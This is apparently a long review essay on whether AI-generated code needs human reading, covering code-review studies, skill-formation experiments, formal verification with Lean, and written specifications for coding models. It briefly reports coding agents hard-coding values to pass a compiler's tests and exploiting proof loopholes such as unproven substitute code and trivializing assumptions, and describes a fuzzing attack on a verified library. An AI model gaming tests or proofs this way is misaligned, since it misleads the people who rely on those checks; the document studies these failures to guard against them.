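In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird compared programmers' reasons for reviewing code at Microsoft with the comments reviewers made. They watched and interviewed 17 employees, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the main reason given by 44% of the programmers, but only 78 of the comments, or 14%, were about defects. Most of those concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Five were about security. The largest group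 of comments, at 29%, suggested improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused lines. The second largest group was comments aimed at understanding the change.

Osmani describes the other 86% as teaching, sharing context, suggesting better approaches and keeping team norms. This overstates how educational the comments were. Only 12 of the 570 comments specifically passed on knowledge, and many of the others were about tidying, which tools can do. Bacchelli and Bird recommended automating those comments and the search for small errors, so that reviewers could look for deeper faults.

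On the other hand, comments are a poor record of learning. Someone who learns how refunds work by reading a change has no reason to write that down, yet all but one of the people interviewed mentioned learning as a motive. The counts also don't show how many defects the reviewers missed.

The survey contains a stronger argument against handing everything to machines. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and 82% said that reviewers who already knew the files gave different feedback. The main difference was depth, and some respondents thought these reviewers were more likely to find subtle defects. People get to know files by working on them and reading changes to them. If a team gives routine review to a machine and saves its people for the hard cases, they will gradually get worse at those cases unless the team finds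 another way to keep them familiar with the code.

### Whether relying on a model weakens the skills that review needs

People who rely on a model may also fail to learn the general skills they need to check its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in an experiment at Anthropic. They recruited 52 developers, more than half with at least seven years of experience, to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before.

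The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, one a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran and the other a program that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that could still write complete and correct answers to both tasks. All of the developers then took a 27-point quiz without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the group without AI had used it anyway, so the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

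The developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference, and they weren't significantly faster. The gap was largest for debugging questions and smallest for questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that developers without the assistant ran into and had to fix. The result matters for code review because reviewers have to notice errors as well as understand the code. But the quiz had only 14 questions, and the researchers hadn't planned to break down the scores by question type.

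Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
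| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The two people in the last row used the model to learn what they had missed by not writing the code, and they did very well. But two people are too few to support a conclusion, and everyone chose their own way of working, so the developers who asked questions may already have been more curious or capable.

While Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of a library, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understood their own programs. They had 54 computer science students build a five-by-five version of tic-tac-toe. One group used a coding agent that edited the files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, also an older model.

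The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code. They did not do clearly worse on the questions about how the page would behave if a piece of code changed. Of the four types of question, this is arguably the closest to a maintainer's work, while some of the others only tested whether students remembered what was in their files. When everyone then had to extend their program without the agent, the two groups did about equally well, though the agent's users had started with better code.

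This experiment also raises a problem for the strict rule, because reading code may be a weak substitute for writing it if the aim is understanding. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. The seven had also scored higher on a test of background knowledge, so review may not explain the whole difference. Even so, they averaged less than the students who had written their own code.

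Other studies point in a similar direction:

- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who had asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone.
- Students in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) considered 45% of their submitted code their own if they had used ChatGPT, against 81% if they hadn't.
- *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site. Signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill, except among people on the rosters of two elite competitions.

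*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautiously concludes from controlled research that AI help often improves people's immediate performance while leaving their unaided ability unchanged or reduced, depending on how they use it. This doesn't prove that AI is eroding skills at scale. The two programming experiments lasted an hour or two, so they can't show whether experienced reviewers get worse after years of relying on a model. They better support concern about beginners, some of whom already take precautions. One junior developer interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) refuses to use any function without understanding the reason for it.

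### Reading in proportion to the risk

Practice seems to be moving away from the strict rule. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of engineers, suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant to people who program with AI. Osmani, who once advised developers to review every line of generated code, now argues in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) that every change needs some review and a person accountable for the decision to ship it, but that the review needn't be a careful human reading. Osmani helps build a tool that writes code and admits to not being neutral.

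Osmani expects every industry to stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust that code. How soon this happens depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo failures that the checks miss. Where both are easy, people can stop reading now.

Böckeler's three factors can be used for a rough calculation of whether a change is worth reading. Let p be the probability that the change contains a serious defect that the automatic checks miss, s the probability that a careful reader would spot it, and L the cost of the failure, including undoing it. Reading the change is worthwhile if it costs less than p × s × L.

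Someone who uses a throwaway script to rename 500 holiday photos by date can check the result by looking in the folder and undo a mistake by going back to a copy, so there is no point in reading the code. If the script deletes the originals and there is no copy, it is well worth taking five minutes to read its 20 lines.

In a shop's checkout, the code that calculates prices is worth reading, but the code that lays out the page is not. Suppose reading a change carefully costs $100, one change in 100 has a serious defect that gets past the checks, and a reader would spot half of these defects. If a pricing mistake would cost $50,000, reading the change saves $250 on average, more than the reading costs. If a layout mistake would cost $500, reading saves only $2.50. The shop can restore the old code within minutes in either case, but after a pricing mistake its staff would also have to correct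 thousands of wrong charges one by one.

The technology publisher O'Reilly (2026) draws a similar line. It recommends a full reading for code that controls logins, permissions or money, code that destroys data, and any change where a bug could stop the service for more than 15 minutes. For low-risk utilities, it recommends a look at the design. For critical code, O'Reilly suggests that engineers answer a short quiz about an agent's change before they submit it. This would test their understanding directly, which seems wise given how little some of the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment understood. O'Reilly estimates that its measures for keeping engineers' understanding up to date add about an hour to each critical change, but the estimate comes from practitioners' accounts of their own work.

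Some medical pumps control how fast a patient receives a drug. Nobody can undo an overdose, and the manufacturer can't test unread code by trying it on patients. If a fatal error costs $10 million, which is a crude way to price a death, and a reader spots half of the defects, paying $100 to have each change read is worthwhile even when only one change in 10,000 has such a defect. But the reader would still miss the other half, so a device like this needs much more than reading.

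### The objection that nobody knows which change is dangerous

Defenders of the strict rule object that a team can't sort its changes this neatly, because nobody knows in advance which ones are dangerous. For example, an agent might write a function for an internal sales report that gives the length of every month as 30 days. That is accurate enough for the report, so the team reasonably leaves the code unread. A year later, another agent reuses the function in the refund feature. A person reads the new code carefully because it involves money, but sees only a call to "days in month" and assumes from the name that it is correct. Customers get the wrong refund even though the team followed the two-cost rule at each step.

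Naur's argument strengthens the objection. Knowing what matters in a program is part of having a theory of it, so a team that has stopped reading the code will also get worse at judging which changes it needs to read.

The main objection to a rule that people read everything is that it doesn't guarantee careful reading. Osmani reports that the typical engineer at Anthropic now merges about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and doubts that anyone can read that much with care. Under the strict rule, people would skim all of it and give refunds no more attention than page layouts. Even Reece, who reads everything, describes the practice as skimming. A defender of the strict rule can answer that a team chooses how much code to accept, and should accept no more than it can read properly. That is surely right for the medical pump, but a shop would have to weigh this limit against the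 improvements it would go without.

Teams can also sort changes by what the code can affect. O'Reilly suggests software that labels each pull request by the files it changes and blocks critical ones until a separate reviewer has checked them. This wouldn't have caught the sales report function, which was outside the billing code. To catch it, the team would need a tool that traces which functions call which, and a rule that someone reads a function in full the first time money depends on it.

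Osmani's second cost also has a problem, because a team can undo a failure only after someone notices it. Customers who receive ten cents too little may not complain for a year, and restoring the old code then does not repay those already underpaid. Böckeler's version of the rule handles this better because it considers the chance of catching a problem separately. Code that can fail unnoticed deserves a closer reading than the apparent harm from a failure would suggest.

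A team that reads code selectively can at least estimate how many dangerous changes it misses. Suppose it carefully reads a random sample of 200 changes it had judged harmless and finds nothing dangerous. Assuming its readers would recognise a dangerous change, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the changes it judges harmless are dangerous. If it accepts 1,000 such changes a month, as many as 15 of them could still be dangerous.

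## The view that generated code should be proved correct

Tests don't cover most inputs, and reviewers miss some defects. Some researchers and engineers therefore want important generated code to be formally verified, meaning that a machine checks a proof that the code meets its specification for every permitted input. For decades, verification cost too much to use on more than a few critical systems. Now that models can write many of the proofs, advocates argue that people could read only the specification and not the code.

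### From a specification to a checked proof

Take the refund program again. A specification might require that no customer ever gets a negative refund or more money back than they paid. In symbols, for every price P ≥ 0, every month length n from 28 to 31 and every number of used days d from 0 to n:

0 ≤ refund(P, n, d) ≤ P

The program that counts the days returns P(1 − d/n), where d is at least 0 and at most n. The fraction d/n is therefore between 0 and 1, and so is 1 − d/n. Multiplying P by a number between 0 and 1 gives a result between 0 and P, so the program meets the specification. This proof covers every price and every day.

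A machine can check a proof only if the proof is written in a formal language, where each step applies a fixed rule. A small program called a kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or a model wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author.

The program that assumes 30-day months returns P(1 − d/30). The same argument now works only if d is at most 30, but the specification only guarantees that d is at most n, which can be 31. An agent could not prove this step, because the refund is negative for a customer who uses all 31 days of May. Attempting the proof exposes this defect even if nobody thought to test the 31st.

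The proof doesn't expose the other error. If the agent changes the program to pay zero whenever the result is negative, the proof succeeds, but customers who cancel partway through May still get too little. The specification never required the program to use the real length of the month.

### The case for reading only the specification

Much of the recent work uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a tool for checking proofs. In February 2026, its creator made the case for proving generated code in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026), which argues that models are increasing the speed and scale of software production faster than people's ability to verify the results. De Moura accepts that skilled engineers, testing and code review make most critical software work today, but doubts that these methods can keep up with models. Even when people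 wrote the code, these methods missed Heartbleed for two years, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users. De Moura has an obvious interest in Lean's success, and is also a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, according to *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026).

De Moura points out that an agent can fit its code to any fixed set of tests. A C compiler that agents built at Anthropic contained values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. A proof covers every input, so fitting the code to particular test cases doesn't work. Proofs can also cover properties that ordinary tests don't measure. If an encryption library takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, an attacker who measures the time can work out the key, even though every output is correct. A specification can forbid the code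 from making any decision that depends on the key.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) starts from the gap between what a user means and what a program does. Someone who asks for a function that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want 1, 2, 3, 4 or may want 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, wants models to translate such requests into specifications that a tool can check. These could range from a few tests on the ambiguous points to a complete mathematical description. Lahiri expects specifications to become the main way people control programs whose code they never see.

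People would then have to understand the specification, and mathematical notation puts most programmers off. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For the refund, this program could add one day's share of the price for each day from the day after cancellation to the end of the month. A model would write the fast formula and prove that the two programs always give the same result. The owner of the business could probably follow the slow version.

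The main obstacle to proving code correct used to be the labour. The engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). ImperialViolet, an engineer with limited experience of proofs, gave several models part of a decompression program and asked them to prove four properties that its inner loop depends on. The models did so in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to reason about.

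In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs, produced with the verification company Theorem, came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is about 1.5 million lines per library, far more than anyone could read. By de Moura's argument, nobody needs to read them, because only the kernel has to check them.

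### lean-zip

The most closely examined example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude agents build it with minimal guidance. The agents first wrote a readable implementation of the compression format and ran zlib's existing tests on it. Then they stated its main properties as theorems and proved them.

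Under the main theorem, anyone who compresses data smaller than 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes) and then decompresses the result gets the original data back, whatever compression level they choose. Write C(x, k) for the result of compressing data x at level k, D for decompression and |x| for the size of x in bytes. Then for every x and k:

if |x| < 2³⁰, then D(C(x, k)) = x

The theorem rules out any loss of data, because if two different files compressed to the same result, D could return only one of them. But it does not require any compression, since a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. Nor does it require that other programs can read the compressed file, and zlib's tests are more useful for checking that. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, so it guarantees nothing about other data an attacker might send.

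The 1 GiB limit is an accident of how the agents built the proof. They capped the number of decompression steps at a value large enough for the proof to work. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have avoided the limit. In a later version, described in slides on Lean's website, the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers any data up to that size. Someone who relies on the specification alone has to notice conditions like the 1 GiB limit, because the original theorem does not cover a 2 GiB backup.

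The proof also made the code easier to improve. Agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change, so the agents could try risky ideas without someone inspecting every line. Lorica (2026), *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that the resulting program compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust, a language known for speed. Some other libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

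### 106 million attempts to break it

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attack on lean-zip in April 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the attacking agent, wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The author then gave Claude the code and several standard tools for finding security faults.

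Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it crash. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, based on known attacks on zlib. None of this turned up a memory fault in lean-zip's own code. That is impressive because programs that handle compressed files have often had security holes. The proofs explain only part of this result, because many modern languages prevent most such faults with checks at run time. Fuzzing for crashes also wouldn't detect a program that returned the wrong data without crashing.

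Claude did find two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, the part that opens ZIP files. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it holds, and the reader used this figure without checking it against the actual size of the file. If the recorded figure in a 156-byte file was several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. Anyone who could upload a file to a service that used this code could shut the service down. The agents had proved nothing about the archive reader, because nobody had specified what it should do with a false size.

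The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every Lean program as it runs and manages its memory. To allocate n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own bookkeeping. A 64-bit computer can't hold a size above 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is that large, the total wraps around past zero to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and copied data from the file into them regardless of that limit. Overwriting neighbouring memory can crash a program, and attackers sometimes use such faults to take it over. The bug affected every version of Lean up to then.

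A proof that the archive reader rejects any size larger than the file would have protected lean-zip from both bugs, since the impossible size reached the runtime through the archive reader. But other Lean programs could still have triggered the runtime bug. No theorem about lean-zip could remove it, because every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works.

The same pattern had appeared in compilers. In 2011 researchers used large numbers of random programs to test CompCert, a C compiler with most of its translation steps proved correct. The blog's author recalls that they found some bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation steps.

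### What a proof has to trust

A proof's trusted base consists of the parts that it assumes to be correct and doesn't cover. For a Lean program, these include the kernel, the compiler, the runtime, the operating system and the processor.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how much damage a fault in this base can do. He changed a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second change that added both changes whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. He could then compile this version once and delete both changes from the source code. The compiler everyone used would still contain them and add them to each new version of itself.

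After that, the source code of the login program and the compiler would show no sign of tampering. Even if someone proved the login program's source correct, the program would still let Thompson in, because the fault isn't in the code the proof covers. The bug in Lean's runtime was accidental, but it was also in code that the proof didn't cover.

One remedy is to make the trusted base smaller. Anthropic's proofs apply to compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler. A proof about Thompson's compiled login program would have to account for the secret password. It would fail only if the specification limited who could log in, so a proof that the program never misuses memory would still succeed.

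Another remedy is to have several independent programs check the same proof. Lean has at least three alternative kernels, written in Rust and in Lean itself, and if two kernels disagree about a proof, one of them has a bug. This matters because Lean's original kernel turned out in 2026 to have a soundness bug that could let it accept a proof of something false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, still describes Lean proofs as important evidence, but recommends extra tests before trusting a proof written by a model.

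The extra caution is reasonable because an agent rewarded for an accepted proof may find loopholes that no honest mathematician would use. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had to guard against several such loopholes when they tested agents. Lean lets programmers attach faster code to a function, so that the computer runs the faster code while any proof concerns the original function. An agent could use this to prove one function correct and run a different one. Agents can also add an assumption that makes the theorem trivial.

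### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Even a perfect trusted base wouldn't help if the specification were wrong. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of refunds, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A model could write a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no elements out of order, so the function meets the specification for every input. A model could prove this in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

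To fix this, the specification must require each amount to appear in the output exactly as often as in the input. If it required only that the output contain every amount in the input and no others, a function given $6.77, $6.43, $6.77 could return $6.43, $6.77 and drop one customer's refund. The earlier refund rule also allows a wrong program, because a program that never refunds anything always returns an amount between 0 and P.

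Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification that the model GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and ruled out duplicates, but it didn't require the result to include all the common elements. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", even though a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

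An automatic check found the problem. It starts from a test with a known answer, such as [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. A good specification should accept this answer and reject altered versions of it. If the check deletes the 3 and the specification still accepts the result, the specification is too weak. Someone must still supply the correct answers, and the check finds only the kinds of mistake that the alterations imitate.

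### Why stating the theorem is now harder than proving it

Several benchmarks measure how well agents can prove code correct. CLEVER contains 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a reference specification in Lean. In its original evaluation, the best system solved only one problem from start to finish. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran newer agents on CLEVER and found that 80 of the reference specifications were faulty, which the benchmark's creators confirmed. The best agent wrote code and proved it correct for 72 of the 78 problems without faults. In an earlier experiment, where agents were given the code and only had to prove it correct, their best system proved all 32 correct CLEVER entries and 159 of 183 on Verina, a similar benchmark.

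Larger programs are harder to prove correct. In Vero, by Ye and colleagues, agents must write and prove 43 whole code bases, with 2,705 specifications in total. Many of the code bases are adapted from popular Python libraries.

In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) also made the agents decide what to prove. An agent received a Python program with a short description and tests, and had to write a Lean version, theorems about it and their proofs. A model then rated, from 0 to 1, how closely the agent's theorems matched a human expert's.

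| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must produce | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, correct entries | Specification and code | Proof | 32 of 32 |
| Verina, correct entries | Specification and code | Proof | 159 of 183 |
| CLEVER, sound problems | Specification | Code and proof | 72 of 78 |
| Vero | Specifications for a whole code base | Code and proofs | 27 of 43 |
| VeriBench | Python program | Lean version, theorems and proofs | 0.156 out of 1 for matching theorems |

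The very low score in the last row, 0.156, needs careful interpretation. It is Gemini 3 Flash's score, while OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code scored about 0.10. All of them used models that have since been surpassed. The score is one model's estimate, not a proof of equivalence, and an agent that chose different but sensible theorems would also score badly. The agents did poorly at proving theorems too. Codex proved only 24% of those it had stated itself. So VeriBench alone can't show that stating theorems is harder than proving them.

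Sosso and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They had agents write specifications from CLEVER's English descriptions, and the best agent produced a valid one for 98.8% of the problems. The agents judged validity themselves, although the researchers inspected the strongest agent's work. That agent could prove its specification equivalent to the reference for no more than 67 of the 161 problems. Most of the failures occurred because the reference was faulty or the English allowed two readings. Models can evidently write reasonable specifications for small, well-described functions, but a reasonable specification may not be the one the user wanted.

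The better reason to think specification is now the harder part is that an agent gets less feedback on it. When a proof is wrong, the kernel rejects it and reports where it failed, so the agent can keep trying until one passes. A wrong specification may not cause any failure. Claude proved its code correct for 34 of the 81 CLEVER problems with a faulty specification or a faulty definition behind it. According to Lahiri, only the user can say whether a specification is right. More computing power helps an agent search for proofs, but it can't supply details such as how long a month is under the company's terms.

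The faults in CLEVER also show how easily experts make mistakes in a formal language. Fifteen of its problems used "and" where they should have used "if". The same mistake in a refund rule would turn "if the customer cancels on the last day, the refund is zero" into "the customer cancels on the last day and the refund is zero". No program could satisfy the second version, because most customers cancel on other days.

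Reading only the specification may also mean reading a lot, because it includes every definition the specification uses. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) describes an experiment in which a verification researcher had Claude translate an old theoretical paper on concurrent programs into Lean. More than 60% of the resulting code consisted of definitions, which a person would have to audit because Lean's kernel can't judge whether they match the paper. Claude sometimes misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and later relied on them, and none of this produced an error message. Ordinary software may need fewer definitions than a theory of concurrent programs.

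### Software that resists specification

For some software, nobody knows how to write a complete specification. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that compilers, encryption libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and the small cores of operating systems suit formal verification. These programs have clear boundaries, people agree on what they should do, and their specifications change little when the code changes. A web browser or a word processor has none of these advantages.

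Even the PDF file format is hard to specify, although it has an official standard. People blame the program when a PDF doesn't open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files in its own way. Galois, a company that does verification for clients, spent several years on a formal specification of PDF for a US defence research project. The result didn't match how real PDF readers behave or define how they should. Clients' own systems are often no easier to specify. Some clients offer two slides as the specification, and others offer 7,000 pages of requirements. When Galois reports that the system contradicts the requirements, the client may reply that it doesn't matter or that they changed it six months ago.

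De Moura answers that verification should begin with the software other programs depend on: encryption, compression, databases, compilers, and the parsers for network messages. A browser without a complete specification would still be safer if it used verified versions of these. AWS has verified Cedar, its software for deciding who may access what, and Microsoft is verifying parts of its encryption library, SymCrypt. Lahiri reports that one system has turned the written standards for 20 network formats into verified parsers.

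Advocates also point out that a partial specification can be worth proving. Lorica suggests that a payment system should never lose money during a transfer or charge the same transaction twice. The refund rule, despite its gaps, would still have caught the 33-cent charge to the customer who cancelled on the 31st. Trying to write a formal version can reveal bugs before anyone finishes a proof. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude model the company's toolkit for building agents in Lean and got 16 proposed bug fixes from a few prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but stress that such a run can't show that the rest of the code is correct. They work for a firm that sells verification, so they gain if clients believe specifications still need experts.

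Lahiri proposes addressing the remaining gaps by asking the user better questions. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different results, and asks the user which result is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on short benchmark problems, the share of correct judgements about generated code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. For the refund, TiCoder could ask whether a customer who cancels after 10 days in May should get $6.77 or $6.67, which anyone who knows the company's terms could answer. But like Monperrus's comparison of two programs, it misses any gap that every candidate fills in the same way.

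## Do specifications and tests settle what the program does?

Few teams write their specifications in mathematics. Most describe what they want in ordinary language and run tests on the result, so the case for leaving code unread depends on how much of the program's behavior the description and tests leave unspecified.

### A page of rules

*Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a short written specification improves generated code. Dhuri, an independent researcher, wrote 50 tasks typical of the software behind banks, insurers and hospitals, such as calculating a partial refund or recording a notice that a customer has paid. Five models did each task twice, once from the task alone and once with a 267-word statement of constraints in front of it. The statement was the same every time and didn't refer to any of the tasks.

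The constraints are rules that a senior engineer in these fields would already know. One rule requires programs to store money as decimals or whole cents and never in binary floating point, the format computers normally use for fractions. Binary floating point can't represent 0.1 exactly, and in Python 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 comes to 0.30000000000000004, so a program that compares three ten-cent payments with a 30-cent bill would treat them as unequal. Another of Dhuri's rules requires the program to check a unique key on each request before acting, so that a repeat has no effect. Without this check, a program could credit a customer twice when a payment company gets no reply to a notice and sends it again. Other rules cover time zones, passwords, database queries, web redirects and access to files.

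Dhuri wrote nine automatic checkers and also ran Bandit, a widely used scanner for security faults in Python, whose developers had no part in the study. Each of the nine checkers looks for one kind of fault that the rules forbid and counts it at most once per program. Dhuri registered the hypotheses in August 2026, fixed the analysis before generating any code, and kept the first answer to every prompt. Without these precautions, a researcher could rerun disappointing answers, or choose the statistics afterwards, and make almost any prompt look good. In September the models wrote 500 programs for less than $20 in total.

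| Model | Faults without the constraints | Faults with the constraints | Tasks where they helped | Tasks where they hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 9 | 24 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 | 21 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 30 | 2 | 24 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 148 | 23 | 95 | 5 |

With the constraints, programs from all five models had fewer faults. The evidence is weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its two sets of programs differed on only ten tasks. The constraints helped on nine of them. If the constraints had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least nine out of ten going the same way would be 22 in 1,024, or about 2%. For each of the other models, the corresponding chance is less than 1 in 50,000. Bandit's count of medium- and high-severity faults fell from 53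 to 11 overall, and it fell for every model.

The checkers made 530 checks on each set of 250 programs. They found a fault in 28% of these checks without the constraints and in 4% with them. Every checker had a matching rule, so each of the 23 remaining faults came from a model breaking a rule in its prompt.

### What Dhuri's study leaves open

Dhuri wrote the constraints, the tasks and the checkers, as well as the book that introduced the constraints. The checkers look for the faults that the constraints name, so the study shows that models mostly follow such rules, but not that the programs had fewer faults of other kinds. Dhuri examined 18 of the checkers' findings by hand and agreed with all of them, but this check also relied on Dhuri's own judgement. Other researchers can at least repeat the scoring, because Dhuri published all 500 programs.

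Bandit is the best safeguard against this problem, but it covers only part of the result. Of the 125 faults removed, 88 were in handling money, where faults fell from 66 to 8, or in handling repeated requests, where they fell from 32 to 2. Dhuri notes that scanners like Bandit have no rules for either. Bandit's results independently confirm an improvement in security, but Dhuri's own checkers found a smaller effect there than for money or repeated requests, with faults in logins and access falling from 19 to 8.

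Sixteen programs were cut off in the middle, 14 of them from prompts with the constraints. Most of the checkers can't read an incomplete program, so they reported no faults in these. When Dhuri left out every affected pair, the checkers' results still showed a clear improvement for each model.

More seriously, Dhuri didn't test whether the programs worked. Nothing in the 267 words defines the length of a month, so a refund program that assumes 30 days could follow every rule, pass all nine checkers and still calculate the wrong refund.

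### Why other studies found less

Many programmers already give coding agents standing instructions in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 open-source projects include such a file. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found no general benefit from these files. They took 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers used such a file and had four agents attempt each task with the developers' file, with a file the agent generated, and with no file. They also tested generated files on 300 tasks from better-known projects.

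The developers' files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and the generated files lowered it slightly. The files also raised costs by more than 20% on average. The agents followed the instructions well, explored more of the code and ran more tests, but didn't solve significantly more tasks. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) also found no general benefit in 288 runs. According to Dhuri, Khatri's agents failed because they couldn't write the required code, and more information about the project wouldn't have helped.

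Dhuri thinks the difference arises because a typical instruction file describes how a team works, while the 267 words state what must be true of the code. This is plausible, and Dhuri cites an experiment by Blain and Noiseux in which a general request for secure code reduced the share of vulnerable programs by only four percentage points. Gloaguen and colleagues themselves recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent couldn't find elsewhere, which could include Dhuri's rules.

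But the studies also measured different things. Gloaguen and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program passed its tests, and a program that stores money in floating point will pass many tests. Dhuri counted broken rules and ran no tests. The same instructions could therefore reduce the number of broken rules without changing how many programs pass their tests.

Some of Dhuri's improvement may also have come from longer reasoning by the models. Garg (2026), in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off*, tested this with ten kinds of simple function. Two strong models scored 59% when they wrote the code directly, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they reasoned about unusual cases first without writing a specification. On easy tasks, much of the apparent benefit of a specification comes from the reasoning that goes into it.

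Dhuri acknowledges the lack of such a comparison as a weakness, but gives two reasons to think the content of the rules mattered. The first is that extra thought alone wouldn't lead a model to use decimals. This isn't convincing, because advice against storing money in floating point is common, and extra thought about a refund may well lead a model to apply it. The second is that two tasks whose text mentioned time zones produced no faults with or without the constraints, which Dhuri takes as a sign that the text had already given the models what they needed. But tasks with no faults to begin with can't show an improvement, whether from the content of the rules or from extra thought.

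On a harder task, a banking service that had to satisfy 20 rules, Garg found some sign that a specification helps if the model writes it as a separate document before the code. A weak model scored 23.8% when it wrote the code directly, and the same when it wrote a specification and the code in one reply. It scored 45% when it wrote the specification first and then built the service from it in a fresh step. This gain could be chance, since the sample was only four, or it could come from running the model twice. A strong model gained only about two points, because it was already close to a perfect score.

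### Adding more rules

According to Dhuri's summary, Dente, Satriani and Papotti found that agents building server software followed their instructions less well as requirements accumulated for the architecture, the database and the code that connects to it. They call this constraint decay. Dhuri's statement listed only seven main constraints, so its success doesn't show that a statement with 70 would work.

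Even without such a decline, a program is more likely to break at least one rule when the list is long. Suppose a model follows each rule 96% of the time, which is roughly what Dhuri's checkers found, and that its lapses are independent. It will follow every rule in 75% of its programs if there are seven rules, but in only 44% if there are 20. If it follows each rule only 90% of the time once the list has grown to 20, the figure falls to 12%.

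Some of the published evidence for longer specifications is also weaker than it looks. Alenezi cites a 73% reduction in security defects when a project has a "constitution" of the kind Spec Kit uses. The figure comes from a case study by Marri in which violations fell from 11 to 3. Dhuri points out that the study covered one developer using one model on one banking application.

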